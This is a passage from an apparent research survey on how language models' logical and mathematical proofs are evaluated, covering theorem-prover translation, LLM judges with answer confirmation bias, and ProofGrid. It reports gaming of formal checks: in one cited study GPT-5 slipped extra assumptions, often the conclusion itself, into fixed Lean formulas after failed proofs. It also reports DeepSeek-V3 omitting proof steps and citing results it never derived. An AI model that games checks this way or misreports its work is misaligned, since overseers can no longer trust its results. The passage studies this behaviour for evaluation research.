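In most of these failures, Vampire could parse the formulas, but its result for the query did not match FOLIO's label. MATP treats a mismatch as a translation error and makes up to three attempts at the translation. Some translations lost information. For example, the translation of a sentence about a BtoB 4u song left out that BtoB 4u is a boy band. Others used different names for "referee observer" in different sentences, or allowed something described as "either a plant or an animal" to be both. Showing GPT-4o its previous attempt did not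 help.

This check missed other mistranslations. In one FOLIO question, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that a pet dog is a type of pet, which is true by definition. GPT-4o translated this as "every dog is a pet", which the premises do not support, so MATP moved a T1 answer to T2.

Mistranslated premises can also pass if the formulas still yield the right label, as in FOLIO's own translation task. GPT-4o's translations were equivalent to FOLIO's formulas for 88% of premises. If errors were independent, every premise would match in only 47% of stories with six premises, yet 71% of the translations that Vampire could run gave FOLIO's label. Mistakes in FOLIO's formulas explain part of the difference, but some of the translations that MATP accepted probably contained errors too.

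If FOLIO's label is wrong, only an incorrect translation can pass the check. MATP identifies faulty annotations in at least seven FOLIO questions. In one, FOLIO's formula makes every professional with a high win ratio a member of the "Big 3".

Brunello and colleagues' audit found that 8.4% of FOLIO's validation labels were wrong. When they ran FOLIO's formulas through a solver, the result contradicted FOLIO's label 18% of the time. In 17.8% of the entries, the English had more than one defensible translation. After they corrected the formulas, the measured translation accuracy of Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, rose from 50.9% to 74.2%. Some of the errors counted against translators are therefore errors in the benchmark. This is probably true of some of MATP's failures on FOLIO too, although its questions came from a different part of the dataset.

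In MATP, the model that writes the proof does not write the formulas. When one model does both, a mistranslation can help its proof pass. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tests whether GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 exploit this, using 203 questions from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, another benchmark of multi-step reasoning. Each model had to write the premises as assumptions in Lean, state the query as a theorem, and prove or refute it. Lean checks that the proof follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions match the English. The paper counts a mistranslation as gaming if it allows a proof that a faithful translation would not, whatever the model's reasons.

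In one condition, the models chose their own answer. In a second, the researchers told them to prove "true" in one run and "false" in another, but let them report failure. A third condition added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. Faithful translations of consistent premises cannot support both answers, so if both proofs succeed, either a translation is unfaithful or the premises are inconsistent.

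When the models chose their own answer on FOLIO and committed to "true" or "false", they were right about 94% of the time. When told to prove the wrong answer, they usually reported failure rather than forcing a proof. In each condition, they proved both "true" and "false" for 7 to 11 questions, but only 0 to 4 remained after the researchers removed eight faulty questions. Seven of the eight had contradictory premises. In one story, James both works in the lab and does not. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean correctly accepted both proofs.

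Kim and colleagues also used Claude Opus 4.5 to examine 124 wrong answers whose proofs Lean had accepted. Claude classified the translation as faithful in 95 of them. A checked proof from a faithful translation should give the right answer, so in those 95 cases either the label was wrong, the English was ambiguous, or Claude missed a mistranslation. Claude classified 35% of the translations as unfaithful with the hint (17 of 49) and 16% without it (12 of 75), although these numbers are small.

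The researchers then split the task into two stages. The model first wrote the assumptions and the theorem, then had to prove the theorem without changing either. GPT-5 added assumptions in the second stage in 107 of 909 runs, often after a first attempt at the proof had failed. In more than half of these cases, it added the conclusion itself. Comparing the two stages exposes such additions. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the fixed formulas, but it made mistakes when first writing them, and the comparison cannot reveal those mistakes.

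One of these mistakes shows that a translation can be wrong even when the label is right and the proof passes a machine check. FOLIO asks whether the United States won the most medals at the last summer Olympics, but the premise is only that it did so in Tokyo. A proof needs another premise connecting Tokyo with those Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 instead translated the premise as if it mentioned the last Olympics, which made it identical to the query. Lean accepted the proof, the label "true" was correct, and the judge missed the error.

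The study tested mainly for wrong answers, conflicting proofs and changed assumptions, and included checks on only a sample of the right answers. It therefore gives stronger evidence that the models seldom forced wrong answers than that their right answers came from faithful translations.

People can still read the formulas, and a language model can help them decide where to start. Brunello and colleagues used Gemma 4 to flag FOLIO translations as doubtful and simulated a reviewer who corrected those first. The dataset would have reached 90% accuracy after the reviewer checked 20% of the entries, compared with 76% when reviewing the original dataset in random order. But the two people who audited FOLIO, both trained in logic, at first disagreed about whether the formulas were correct in 9.1% of entries.

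## Can a language model judge whether a proof is valid?

A theorem prover needs proofs translated into formulas. MATP failed to analyze about a third of the answers on FOLIO, even though its stories are short and fairly simple. Olympiad solutions and legal arguments are much harder to translate and often have no gold proof. For these, researchers use judges, which are language models that read and grade another model's proof. A judge can handle free prose, but it can also make mistakes, so researchers have to measure how often its verdicts are right.

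### Grades, first errors and step scores

Many judges give the whole proof a single grade, such as pass/fail or the 0 to 7 points used at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Others look for the first error. In ProcessBench, a collection of step-by-step mathematics solutions, the judge must identify the earliest wrong step or conclude that every step is correct. The score is the harmonic mean of the judge's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones (*Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, 2026), so a judge that accepts every solution scores zero.

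A process reward model is a language model trained to score each step of a solution. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the preceding text. Later steps inherit the error, so the paper labels each opening stretch of a solution instead of each isolated step. Researchers can then reject a solution if its lowest score falls below a threshold.

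### Right answers with planted flaws

A model that can solve a problem may grade a solution by checking its final answer and pay little attention to the steps. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with VAIR ("valid answer, invalid reasoning"), a dataset of 1,001 mathematics solutions. Each solution ends in the right answer but contains one of four kinds of planted flaw.

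| Flaw | Solutions | What the researchers changed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | 258 | They removed a fact from the question that the solution uses. | The question asks how many students are doing homework but gives no class size, and the solution assumes 24 students. |
| Shuffled steps | 259 | They put the steps in random order. | The solution adds up Jake's viewing hours before working out the hours for each day. |
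| Missing step | 228 | They deleted an essential inference. | Henry has 40 miles of a bike trip left after his first stop, and the solution goes straight to the 25 miles between his stops. |
| Circular reasoning | 256 | They had a language model replace the calculation with empty assertions. | Jeff has 20 trucks because that number is "axiomatically mandated". |

There were also two control sets of 861 solutions each, one pairing sound reasoning with right answers and the other pairing flawed reasoning with wrong answers. Nine models, given instructions and worked examples, graded all the solutions from 0 to 3. They also solved the original problems. A grade counted as correct if it was 3 for a sound solution or below 3 for a flawed one. The researchers gave 195 American adults a smaller version of the test.

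| Task | Nine models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | At least 94.7% | 80.8% |
| Accepting sound solutions | 90.5% to 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Rejecting flawed solutions with wrong answers | At least 97.4% | 80.3% |
| Rejecting flawed solutions with right answers | 25.2% to 83.4% | 74.5% |

OpenAI's o1 had the lowest score in the last row and Claude Fable 5 the highest. GPT 5 rejected 51.6% of these solutions and Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.9%. People graded solutions faster than they solved problems, but the models wrote longer chains of thought when grading VAIR solutions than when solving problems.

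The comparison with people is imperfect because people graded only solutions to grade-school problems from GSM8K, while the models also graded solutions to harder competition problems, on which they did worse. People also rejected about 17% of the sound solutions, so some of their correct rejections may reflect general strictness. When accuracy on sound solutions is averaged with accuracy on VAIR, people score 79%, GPT 5 at most 74%, and Claude Fable 5 at least 87%, so by this measure the best models judged better than the people in the study.

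### Does the right answer mislead the judge?

According to Sun and colleagues, the models fail because of answer confirmation bias. A judge with this bias works out the answer, finds that it matches the proof's answer, and then overlooks or excuses flaws in the steps.

Another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, used the judges' chains of thought to classify whether each judge had solved the problem itself or followed the solution line by line, and whether it had missed, excused or penalized the flaw. Judges often solved the problem first and then missed or excused the flaw, but they rarely excused it when the answer was wrong. DeepSeek R1, for example, noted that Henry's solution never used the 15 miles between his second stop and the end of the trip, but wrote that the student must have used the number "internally" and gave full marks. Haiku's classifications matched the researchers' own in only about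 three-quarters of 100 samples, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

The researchers also used probes, simple classifiers that predict something from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads and writes. They trained one on GPT-oss-20B, an open OpenAI model, to separate valid solutions that the model had accepted from flawed ones that it had rejected. The probe was 89% accurate on new examples of these two kinds, but less than 50% accurate on flawed solutions that the model had accepted. As the model wrote its evaluation of those solutions, the probe's estimate that the solution was valid rose from about 0.5 to more than 0.8. Sun and colleagues conclude that the right answer gradually overrides the model's representation of the flaw. However, the model's verdict was correct in every training example, so the probe may have learned to predict the verdict, in which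 case it would fail whenever the verdict was wrong, whatever the cause.

Patching tests whether the final answer affects a model's verdict on a solution. The researchers added one to the final answer of a flawed solution that a model had accepted, and recorded the model's activations at that answer. They then inserted these activations while the model read the original solution. Between 52% and 86% of the verdicts changed from "correct" to "incorrect", depending on which of four open models they tested. This shows that the right answer helped cause the original verdict. But a solution with a wrong answer should be rejected even if its steps are sound. In one of the paper's examples, the patched model wrote that a coefficient should be 21 instead of 22, but still did not criticize the empty reasoning. The experiment shows that the models rely on the answer, but not that they would have detected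 the flaw without it.

Process reward models had similar trouble, although they are trained to check each step. Three of them, along with Jev, a model that grades whole solutions, rejected between 41.6% and 67.8% of the VAIR solutions. Sun and colleagues suspect that the training labels are part of the cause. To avoid paying people to label steps, developers often have a language model continue a solution many times from a given step, and score the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. A strong model can recover from a gap or a misplaced line, so a flawed step can still get a high score. A process reward model trained on these scores therefore learns partly from final answers, which checking the steps is supposed to avoid.

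### Is a shuffled solution invalid?

Two of the four flaws may be faults of writing more than of logic. Jake's shuffled solution contains every calculation it needs, and a reader can put them back in order. The grading instructions give a shuffled solution as an example of work that deserves 1 out of 3, so a judge that gave full marks did not follow them. But GPT-5.4's assessment that the order was "not ideal" and the logic had no flaw is mathematically defensible.

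Missing steps raise the problem of skipped inferences again. The 25 miles in Henry's solution do follow from the question, and PrOntoQA's "skip" metric was designed to forgive gaps like this. People did little better than chance on missing steps. Even experts do not always agree on what a proof requires. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013), 109 research mathematicians disagreed substantially about whether one calculus argument was valid. This disagreement may not be typical, since *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof* (Weber and Czocher, 2019) found strong agreement among 94 mathematicians about proofs that used standard methods.

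Missing premises and circular reasoning are clearer faults. The table shows how often two open models rejected each kind of flawed solution.

| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7% | 100.0% |
| Missing premise | 68.2% | 73.2% |
| Missing step | 41.1% | 37.5% |
| Shuffled steps | 22.8% | 50.0% |

GPT-oss-20B averages 56% over all four flaws but 81% over the first two rows, and Qwen3-235B averages 65% and 87%. Much of the apparent failure therefore comes from counting out-of-order steps and gaps as invalid reasoning. Missing premises are still a serious problem, because both models accepted more than a quarter of the solutions that relied on a fact not given in the question. PaLM's proofs on ProofWriter often had this fault, and a judge that misses it would overstate how many logical proofs are valid.

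VAIR has no category for an ordinary false step in the middle of a solution. *Beyond the Answer Key* (Mazdarani and Toxtli, 2026) tested that case with simple equations such as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5. Some of its solutions contain an arithmetic error in one line but still end with the right answer. GPT-OSS 20B rejected 98.3% of these when the rest of the solution followed the usual method, which suggests that a right answer does not stop a judge from catching a plain miscalculation.

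### Valid proofs that look unusual

Model judges can also reject valid proofs. Mazdarani and Toxtli wrote valid solutions that take an unnecessary detour, such as doubling both sides to get 8x + 14 = 4x − 10 before solving for x. A program checked every step using exact arithmetic. Three small open models (GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-Reasoning) accepted 92% to 98% of the standard solutions but rejected 75.6% to 85.3% of the valid unusual ones. Across all the unusual solutions, including flawed ones, they correctly located the first error, or reported that there was none, only 14% to 24% of the time.

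Larger models may handle such detours better, but the result is still a reason for caution with logical benchmarks, where a question can have many valid proofs. One reason to use a judge instead of a gold proof is to give credit for all of them. A judge that rejects valid proofs because they take an unfamiliar route would have the same weakness as exact matching, and its users would have no gold proof to check its rejections against.

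### How well do judges agree with experts?

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven judges with 48 experts on more than 1,300 model-written proofs for 272 university-level problems. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs.

| Judge | Proofs passed | Share of flawed proofs passed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% |

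DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate was closest to the experts', but only because its errors partly canceled out. It passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts had failed and failed 12.3% of those they had passed. About 18% of the proofs it passed were flawed. The errors also varied by subject. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama 4 Maverick graded combinatorics proofs 0.36 too high on average, while DeepSeek-V3 graded complex analysis proofs 0.14 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the experts accepted complex analysis proofs that skipped routine steps, while the model judges marked them down.

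In QEDBench, judges received grading guidelines that experts had refined for each problem. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) gave six models only the problem and the proof. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, so a coin toss would score 50%. On three collections of Olympiad proofs with human grades, scores ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models were much less consistent when they judged the same proof three times.

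Most of the small models' extra errors came from accepting flawed proofs. Naik and colleagues report that the judge sometimes repeated the faulty argument word for word and endorsed it, and sometimes made up the missing argument and gave the proof credit for it, much as DeepSeek R1 did for Henry's solution. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) reports a similar bias toward accepting flawed solutions among judges that check step by step.

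### What makes a judge more reliable?

Stricter instructions are not enough to make a model a reliable judge of proofs. When Naik and colleagues used a prompt that demanded a rigorous step-by-step check, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs but also rejected many correct ones, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3 percentage points. More detailed guidelines may not help either. In QEDBench, GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts was 0.69 with general guidelines and 0.67 with guidelines that penalized the use of advanced theorems without proof. The model seems to have largely ignored the difference, because the experts had graded by the general guidelines and fully applying the stricter ones should have lowered the correlation more.

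Naik and colleagues had more success by combining prompts that target different faults. One of them, "Proof Repair", uses the model's tendency to fill gaps by telling it to work out what changes would make the proof correct, and to reject the proof if it needs any. With a set of 12 prompts, GPT-OSS-120B found the actual error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs at least once, compared with 108 using the strictest prompt alone. Rejecting a proof after any negative verdict would exclude too many good ones, so the final version makes 12 calls with eight different prompts and accepts a proof if at least eight calls return a positive verdict. This raised the small models' balanced accuracy by up to 9 points and their consistency by up to 16. The researchers tuned the prompts on one model and one dataset, and the gains carried over to others.

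A reference solution also helps. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They measured agreement between graders with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalizes large differences in grades most heavily. Two experts had a kappa of 0.76. With standard prompts, the best models scored below 0.70 with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and at most 0.53 without them. Some smaller models did worse with the extra material because they failed to follow it.

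Ospanov and colleagues had a model argue for each possible grade and then repeatedly rate how fair each grade was. For Gemini 3 Pro, this raised agreement to 0.63, from 0.46 for the best result obtained by taking the most common of 16 grades. It did not raise agreement for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which already scored 0.66.

Given a reference solution, an inexpensive model can grade proofs pass or fail as well as an expensive one. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, found that GPT-OSS-120B agreed with human verdicts on 87.5% of 200 Olympiad proofs and Claude Opus 4.7 on 85.5%, a difference too small to be meaningful. These figures are less impressive than they look, because a judge that failed every proof would have agreed with the human verdicts on 71.5%.

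Grayzel also combined three judges on the full set of 1,000 proofs. When a majority had to approve, the panel passed 91% of the good proofs, but a quarter of the proofs it passed were flawed. When all three had to approve, it passed 78% of the good proofs, and about one in seven of the proofs it passed was flawed. Voting works less well when a model keeps making the same mistake. In Mazdarani and Toxtli's study, taking the majority of seven answers from GPT-OSS 20B lowered its accuracy on unusual solutions from 54% to 31%.

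Extra training gave mixed results on the same equations. After training on correct verdicts with explanations, GPT-OSS 20B accepted 94.7% of the valid unusual solutions, up from 24.4%. Qwen3-14B mostly became more lenient after the same training. It also accepted far more of the valid unusual solutions, but it rejected only 10.6% of the unusual solutions with a bad step and a right answer, down from 73.9%.

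### Reading a proof score that comes from a judge

Let v again be the share of questions with a valid proof. Let f be the share of invalid proofs that a judge accepts, and r the share of valid proofs that it rejects. The judge's reported proof accuracy is

p = v(1 − r) + (1 − v)f, and therefore v = (p − f) / (1 − r − f).

Suppose one model gives valid proofs for 50% of questions and another for 90%. A judge with DeepSeek-V3's error rates in QEDBench would report 64% and 83%. It would rank the models correctly, but shrink the gap between them from 40 points to 19 and overstate the weaker model's score by 14 points.

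The correction works only if f and r are the same for every model, and answer confirmation bias makes that unlikely. Suppose a judge accepts every valid proof, 48% of invalid proofs with a right label (GPT 5's rate on VAIR), and 2% of invalid proofs with a wrong one. Two models each give valid proofs for half the questions. On the rest, the first model gets the label right 20% of the time, and the second, using a shortcut, gets it right 80% of the time. The judge would report proof accuracies of 56% and 69%, a gap due entirely to the second model's higher label accuracy.

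Judging reasoning by its final answer is more reasonable when answers are hard to guess. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, found that a right final answer predicted almost perfectly whether experts would call the reasoning sound. Of 178 incorrect steps in solutions with right answers, 175 were calculation slips. But on a logic benchmark with two or three labels, a model can easily get the label right without a valid proof.

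A benchmark that uses a judge should therefore report f and r along with the proof scores, and measure f on invalid proofs with correct labels. It should also state its rule for skipped steps, since the same judge can look lenient or harsh depending on how large a gap the human graders allow. If a program generates the questions, researchers can plant errors in the gold proofs, as in MATP, and estimate f without paying experts. To estimate r, they need valid proofs that differ from the gold ones, because a judge that accepts every gold proof may still reject other valid ones.

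## Do stronger models write valid logical proofs?

Newer models get far more labels right than PaLM or InstructGPT did, but that doesn't mean a larger share of their right labels come with valid proofs. Two studies that compare weak and strong models have conflicting results. Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024) report in *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs* that the gap between right answers and right reasoning widens as models get larger. Arkoudas and Batzoglou, who cite that result, found that the gap shrinks in the best models.

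### A gap that grew with size

Nguyen and colleagues asked models factual questions of two or more hops and compared their chains of thought with Freebase, a knowledge graph that stores facts as links between pairs of things. For example, one can find Justin Bieber's brother by following a link from Justin Bieber to his father, Jeremy, and another from Jeremy to his son Jaxon.

Each prompt contained five solved questions, so that the models would write one fact per step in a fixed format. A program matched every step to the most similar facts in Freebase and marked an error if nothing was similar enough. It then checked that each step began where the previous one ended and that the chain reached the right answer. The paper calls a chain that passes "faithful", but the test does not measure how the model reached its answer. The program's F1 was 89% for correct chains and 91% for incorrect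 ones, measured against two experts' verdicts on 100 of ChatGPT's responses.

| Model (parameters) | ComplexWebQuestions: answers | Chains | Gap | GrailQA: answers | Chains | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (7B) | 36.5 | 25.2 | 11.3 | 16.4 | 2.1 | 14.2 |
| Qwen (7B) | 32.5 | 19.4 | 13.1 | 13.4 | 1.6 | 11.7 |
| Qwen (14B) | 40.4 | 27.4 | 13.0 | 18.8 | 2.1 | 16.7 |
| Vicuna (33B) | 44.5 | 15.9 | 28.6 | 18.3 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
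| LLaMA2 (70B) | 49.8 | 34.0 | 15.8 | 22.1 | 2.9 | 19.2 |
| ChatGPT (reportedly 175B) | 49.9 | 37.1 | 12.7 | 23.7 | 4.2 | 19.5 |

The gap averaged about 16 points on each set of questions. It grew with model size on GrailQA but not on ComplexWebQuestions, where Vicuna had the largest gap and ChatGPT had a smaller one than either Qwen model.

The percentage-point gap between correct answers and correct chains is also misleading when scores are low, because a model that gets everything wrong has a gap of zero. ChatGPT, the largest model, had the highest ratio of correct chains to correct answers on both sets (74% and 18%), so it reasoned best by that measure.

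In the notation used earlier, the gap is A − v = (1 − v)g, so it narrows as v rises unless g rises too. If we treat the published scores as shares of questions, g was about 15% for Mistral and 20% for ChatGPT on both sets. ChatGPT's higher g fits Nguyen and colleagues' explanation that larger models know more of the answers and can give them without reasoning. Most of the errors they found were wrong facts rather than bad inferences, and some of the supposedly wrong facts may have been true statements that Freebase lacks.

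When a logic benchmark uses abstract content, a model can't rely on recalled facts, so the share of invalid proofs that still reach the correct label (g) is less likely to rise. If g stays at 50% while the share of valid proofs (v) goes from 20% to 90%, the gap between label accuracy and v falls from 40 points to 5.

Larger models can also do better than smaller ones on both answer accuracy and reasoning, yet still score lower on reasoning than on answers. In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025), human graders compared models' reasoning hops with the reference hops on MuSiQue, a difficult set of factual questions. The larger models' chains fully matched the reference on 45% to 65% of questions, and their answer accuracy was relatively high. The smaller models did poorly on both measures.

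### Proofs about nothing in particular

Arkoudas and Batzoglou's benchmark, ProofGrid, removes all factual content by using meaningless letters in its problems. Models write most of their proofs in NDL, a small formal language that the prompt explains in a few pages. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of Language Models With Formal Proofs* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2025) describes the first version, which tested 15 models. The 2026 version has 15 tasks and tested 24 models on the main ones.

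Suppose A stands for "Fae is a cat", B for "Fae is a carnivore" and C for "Fae is herbivorous". An NDL proof that Fae is not herbivorous if Fae is a cat would look like this:

```
assert premise-1 := (A ==> B)
assert premise-2 := (B ==> ~C)
# Goal: (A ==> ~C)

assume A {
  B BY mp on premise-1, A;
  (~C) BY mp on premise-2, B
}
```

The arrow means "if ... then", ~ means "not", and mp stands for modus ponens. Each step gives its conclusion, then a rule, then the statements the rule applies to. The proof assumes A and derives ~C from it, which shows that if A holds, so does ~C.

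ProofGrid has four kinds of task:

- **Writing:** the model proves a conclusion from premises.
- **Checking:** the model decides whether a proof is correct and, if not, identifies the first error.
- **Masking:** the model fills in formulas and rule names that the researchers have hidden.
- **Gap-filling:** the model supplies whole missing sections of a proof.

Three of the 15 tasks use equations instead of NDL, with proofs that rewrite one expression into another step by step.

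A program checks every proof. In NDL, each step must apply one of 24 rules, using only premises, current assumptions and earlier conclusions. A model therefore can't pass by stating the conclusion and leaving the program to find the proof, as it could with MATP. Some harder problems use a looser language in which a step may draw any conclusion that follows from at most five cited statements. The limit prevents a model from citing a long list of premises and deriving the goal in one step. On those problems, o3 wrote correct proofs 22% of the time and o4-mini 6%.

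### Planning a proof and writing it down

A strict checker rejects a proof for a misplaced bracket, even if the reasoning is sound. In one problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro explained a correct strategy in English but misread how NDL groups statements joined by "and". In NDL, P & Q & R means P & (Q & R), so taking the left part gives P. Gemini wrote that it gives P & Q. P & Q follows from P & Q & R, but not by the rule Gemini named.

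Arkoudas and Batzoglou therefore built a second, more lenient checker. It repairs missing semicolons and brackets, then checks each step of the proof in order. It ignores minor errors, such as writing "not not A" for "A", swapping the two sides of an "and", or naming the left-hand version of a rule instead of the right-hand one. It stops at the first serious error, such as a conclusion that does not follow. In o4-mini's 400 proofs of the easier problems, it ignored 1,012 minor errors, about 2.5 per proof.

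The easier writing problems typically involve three letters. Of the shortest correct proofs that any model found for each problem, half have 19 lines or fewer. The 200 harder problems typically have ten premises and 18 letters, and all describe faulty circuits. The premises state what each gate outputs if it works normally, and that the circuit's output is wrong. The model has to prove that at least one gate is faulty. The table shows the share of problems for which each model wrote a correct proof.

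| Model | Easier, forgiving | Easier, strict | Harder, forgiving | Harder, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 92% | 94% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 93% | 14% | 10% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 84% | 87% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 60% | 36% | 3% |
| o3 | 80% | 53% | 39% | 6% |
| o4-mini | 57% | 30% | 2% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 49% | 26% | 5% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35% | 23% | 1% | 0% |
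| Llama 3.1 405B | 16% | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the easier problems, the forgiving checker raised scores by 19 points on average. GPT-4o gained only 5 points because it seldom produced a good plan, and Claude Opus 4.5 gained 6 because most of its proofs were already correct. Models that scored between these two gained the most, which suggests that they often found a way to prove the conclusion but could not write the proof accurately.

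Other plans were wrong from the start. In one problem, GPT-5 had to derive A, and one of the premises gave "not C, or A". GPT-5 considered the two cases separately. A is given in the second case, but in the "not C" case GPT-5 asserted A without deriving it. A valid proof assumes "not A" and uses the premises to derive both C and "not C".

Some models left out part or all of the proof. Half of DeepSeek-V3's proofs of the circuit problems contain comments with words such as "skip" or "omit". In one, the model wrote that it had left out the details because the proof was long and complex, then cited a result it had never derived. o3 submitted no proof on 20 of the 200 problems.

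Size alone did not produce valid proofs. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, scored about the same as GPT-4o on the easier problems. Reasoning models such as o3 did much better, which is consistent with the difference between general and reasoning models reported in MATP.

### Similar answer scores, different proofs

Some of these models differed much less on tests that score only answers. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 scored 87.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91% and DeepSeek-V3.1 91.5%. With the forgiving checker, GPT-4.1 proved 35% of ProofGrid's easier problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro 94% and DeepSeek-V3.1 49%. The 2025 paper reports that GPT-4o scored over 98% on PrOntoQA but averaged 13% on ProofGrid.

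These comparisons change the problems and the notation as well as the scoring, so they don't show how many right answers came from invalid reasoning. ProofGrid's checking task contains 300 proofs, half of them wrong. It gives a closer comparison because it scores the same responses in two ways. One score counts only whether the model correctly accepts or rejects each proof. The other also requires a model that rejects a proof to identify the first error and its type.

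| Model | Right verdict | Right verdict and error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 94% | 3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | 92% | 2 points |
| o3 | 92% | 82% | 10 points |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 69% | 60% | 9 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 47% | 17 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46% | 23% | 23 points |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 23% | 28 points |

This is the main evidence for Arkoudas and Batzoglou's view that the gap shrinks in the best models, which they attribute to less reliance on superficial patterns. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 94% shows real skill, because even if the model accepted every correct proof, it must have identified the first error in about 88% of the flawed ones.

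But the gap also depends on how often a model rejects proofs, since only a rejection needs an explanation. Llama 3.1 405B accepted 84% of the proofs, which helps explain why its gap is slightly smaller than o3's even though it did much worse on the task. DeepSeek-V3 rejected 291 of the 300 proofs, so it had to explain nearly every verdict. The task also measures how well models check proofs, and a model that checks proofs well may still write poor ones. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 92% on this task and 14% on the circuit problems.

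### Models that reject their own inferences

Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often write an invalid inference in a proof but reject the same inference when given it alone. For example, a model might use "Every cat is a carnivore" to conclude that every carnivore is a cat, yet answer "no" when asked whether that follows. They measured this with an Epistemic Stability Index, which compares a model's outputs on related tasks, such as writing proofs and judging single inferences, and found that even the best models were highly unstable.

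Models also gave contradictory answers within the checking task. De Morgan's law turns "not both P and Q" into "not P, or not Q". GPT-5 marked a step in one proof as an error because the step applied this law and removed a double negation at the same time, but it accepted the same shortcut in another proof. GPT-4.1 rejected a correct proof and then, in the space for describing the error, wrote that there was none.

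Some of this inconsistency may be chance, since a model can give different answers to the same question. The GPT-5 example also concerns NDL's rules rather than logical validity, since the shortened step is valid. But if a model regularly rejects its own bad inferences, a lack of relevant logical knowledge doesn't fully explain why it wrote them. Nguyen and colleagues found something similar with factual chains. On ComplexWebQuestions, models given no solved examples told valid chains from invalid ones 75% to 93% of the time, far more often than they wrote correct chains themselves.

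### Is the notation to blame?

The models had almost certainly seen very little NDL in training, and even a good logician makes mistakes in a new formal language. A low score might reflect trouble with the notation more than poor reasoning. Arkoudas and Batzoglou take this objection seriously, but reply that NDL is simple and resembles languages the models know well, and that the prompt includes examples. They also consider following a short list of new rules to be part of reasoning.

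The objection applies most to the weakest models. In the gap-filling task, most of GPT-4o's proofs had syntax errors that even the forgiving checker could not repair, so it never checked their logic. The researchers looked at some failed proofs from weak models and saw logical errors further on, but did not count these errors. GPT-4o's 15% on the easier problems is therefore poor evidence of how well it reasons in English.

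The notation is a much less convincing explanation for Claude Opus 4.5's result on the circuit problems. Claude made about 4 repairable slips per 100 lines of proof, the lowest rate of any model, but solved only 14% of the problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro made slips at a higher rate and solved 94%. The notation does explain much of the difference between Gemini's strict and forgiving scores.

The two kinds of failure would be easier to separate if models wrote the same proofs in English and these were then translated for a theorem prover, as in LogicGraph. Gemini 3 Pro did well on LogicGraph's problems, so strong models can write valid proofs in either form. However, ProofGrid's main tests cover only propositional logic and equations, not statements with "all" or "some".

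### Proofs of several hundred lines

Arkoudas and Batzoglou also tested four of the strongest models of early 2026 on sets of 50 much longer proofs. The checking set has proofs of 720 to 987 lines, and the other two have a median of about 400 lines. The masking and gap-filling scores below come from the forgiving checker.

| Model | Checking | Masking | Gap-filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44% | 38% | 51% |
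| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 32% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 34% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65% | 6% | 0% |

Only 9 of the 50 proofs in the checking set contain an error, so a model that accepted all of them would have scored 82%. Grading only the verdicts raised the scores by at most 4 points. This gap was small because the verdicts themselves were poor, so a small gap does not prove that a model reasons well.

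The masking scores are compatible with very reliable individual steps. If a proof has 500 masks and a model has an independent 99.8% chance of filling each one correctly, it will complete the whole proof correctly 37% of the time, close to GPT-5.4's score. Small improvements in reliability would therefore sharply raise the scores on long proofs.

By December 2026, developers had released stronger models than any in these tests, so the scores on long proofs probably understate what the best models can now do. On short propositional problems, the best models already had little room to improve in early 2026, when their proofs passed the forgiving checker 99% of the time.

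## How often do right answers in mathematics rest on bad proofs?

Most mathematics benchmarks ask for a number or a formula, and a blind guess at either is almost always wrong. A right answer should therefore be better evidence of a valid proof than a right label on a benchmark with two or three options. But a model can also try a few cases, spot a pattern and report the value that fits it, which is often right even though the model hasn't proved it.

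### A right answer from an argument that proves nothing

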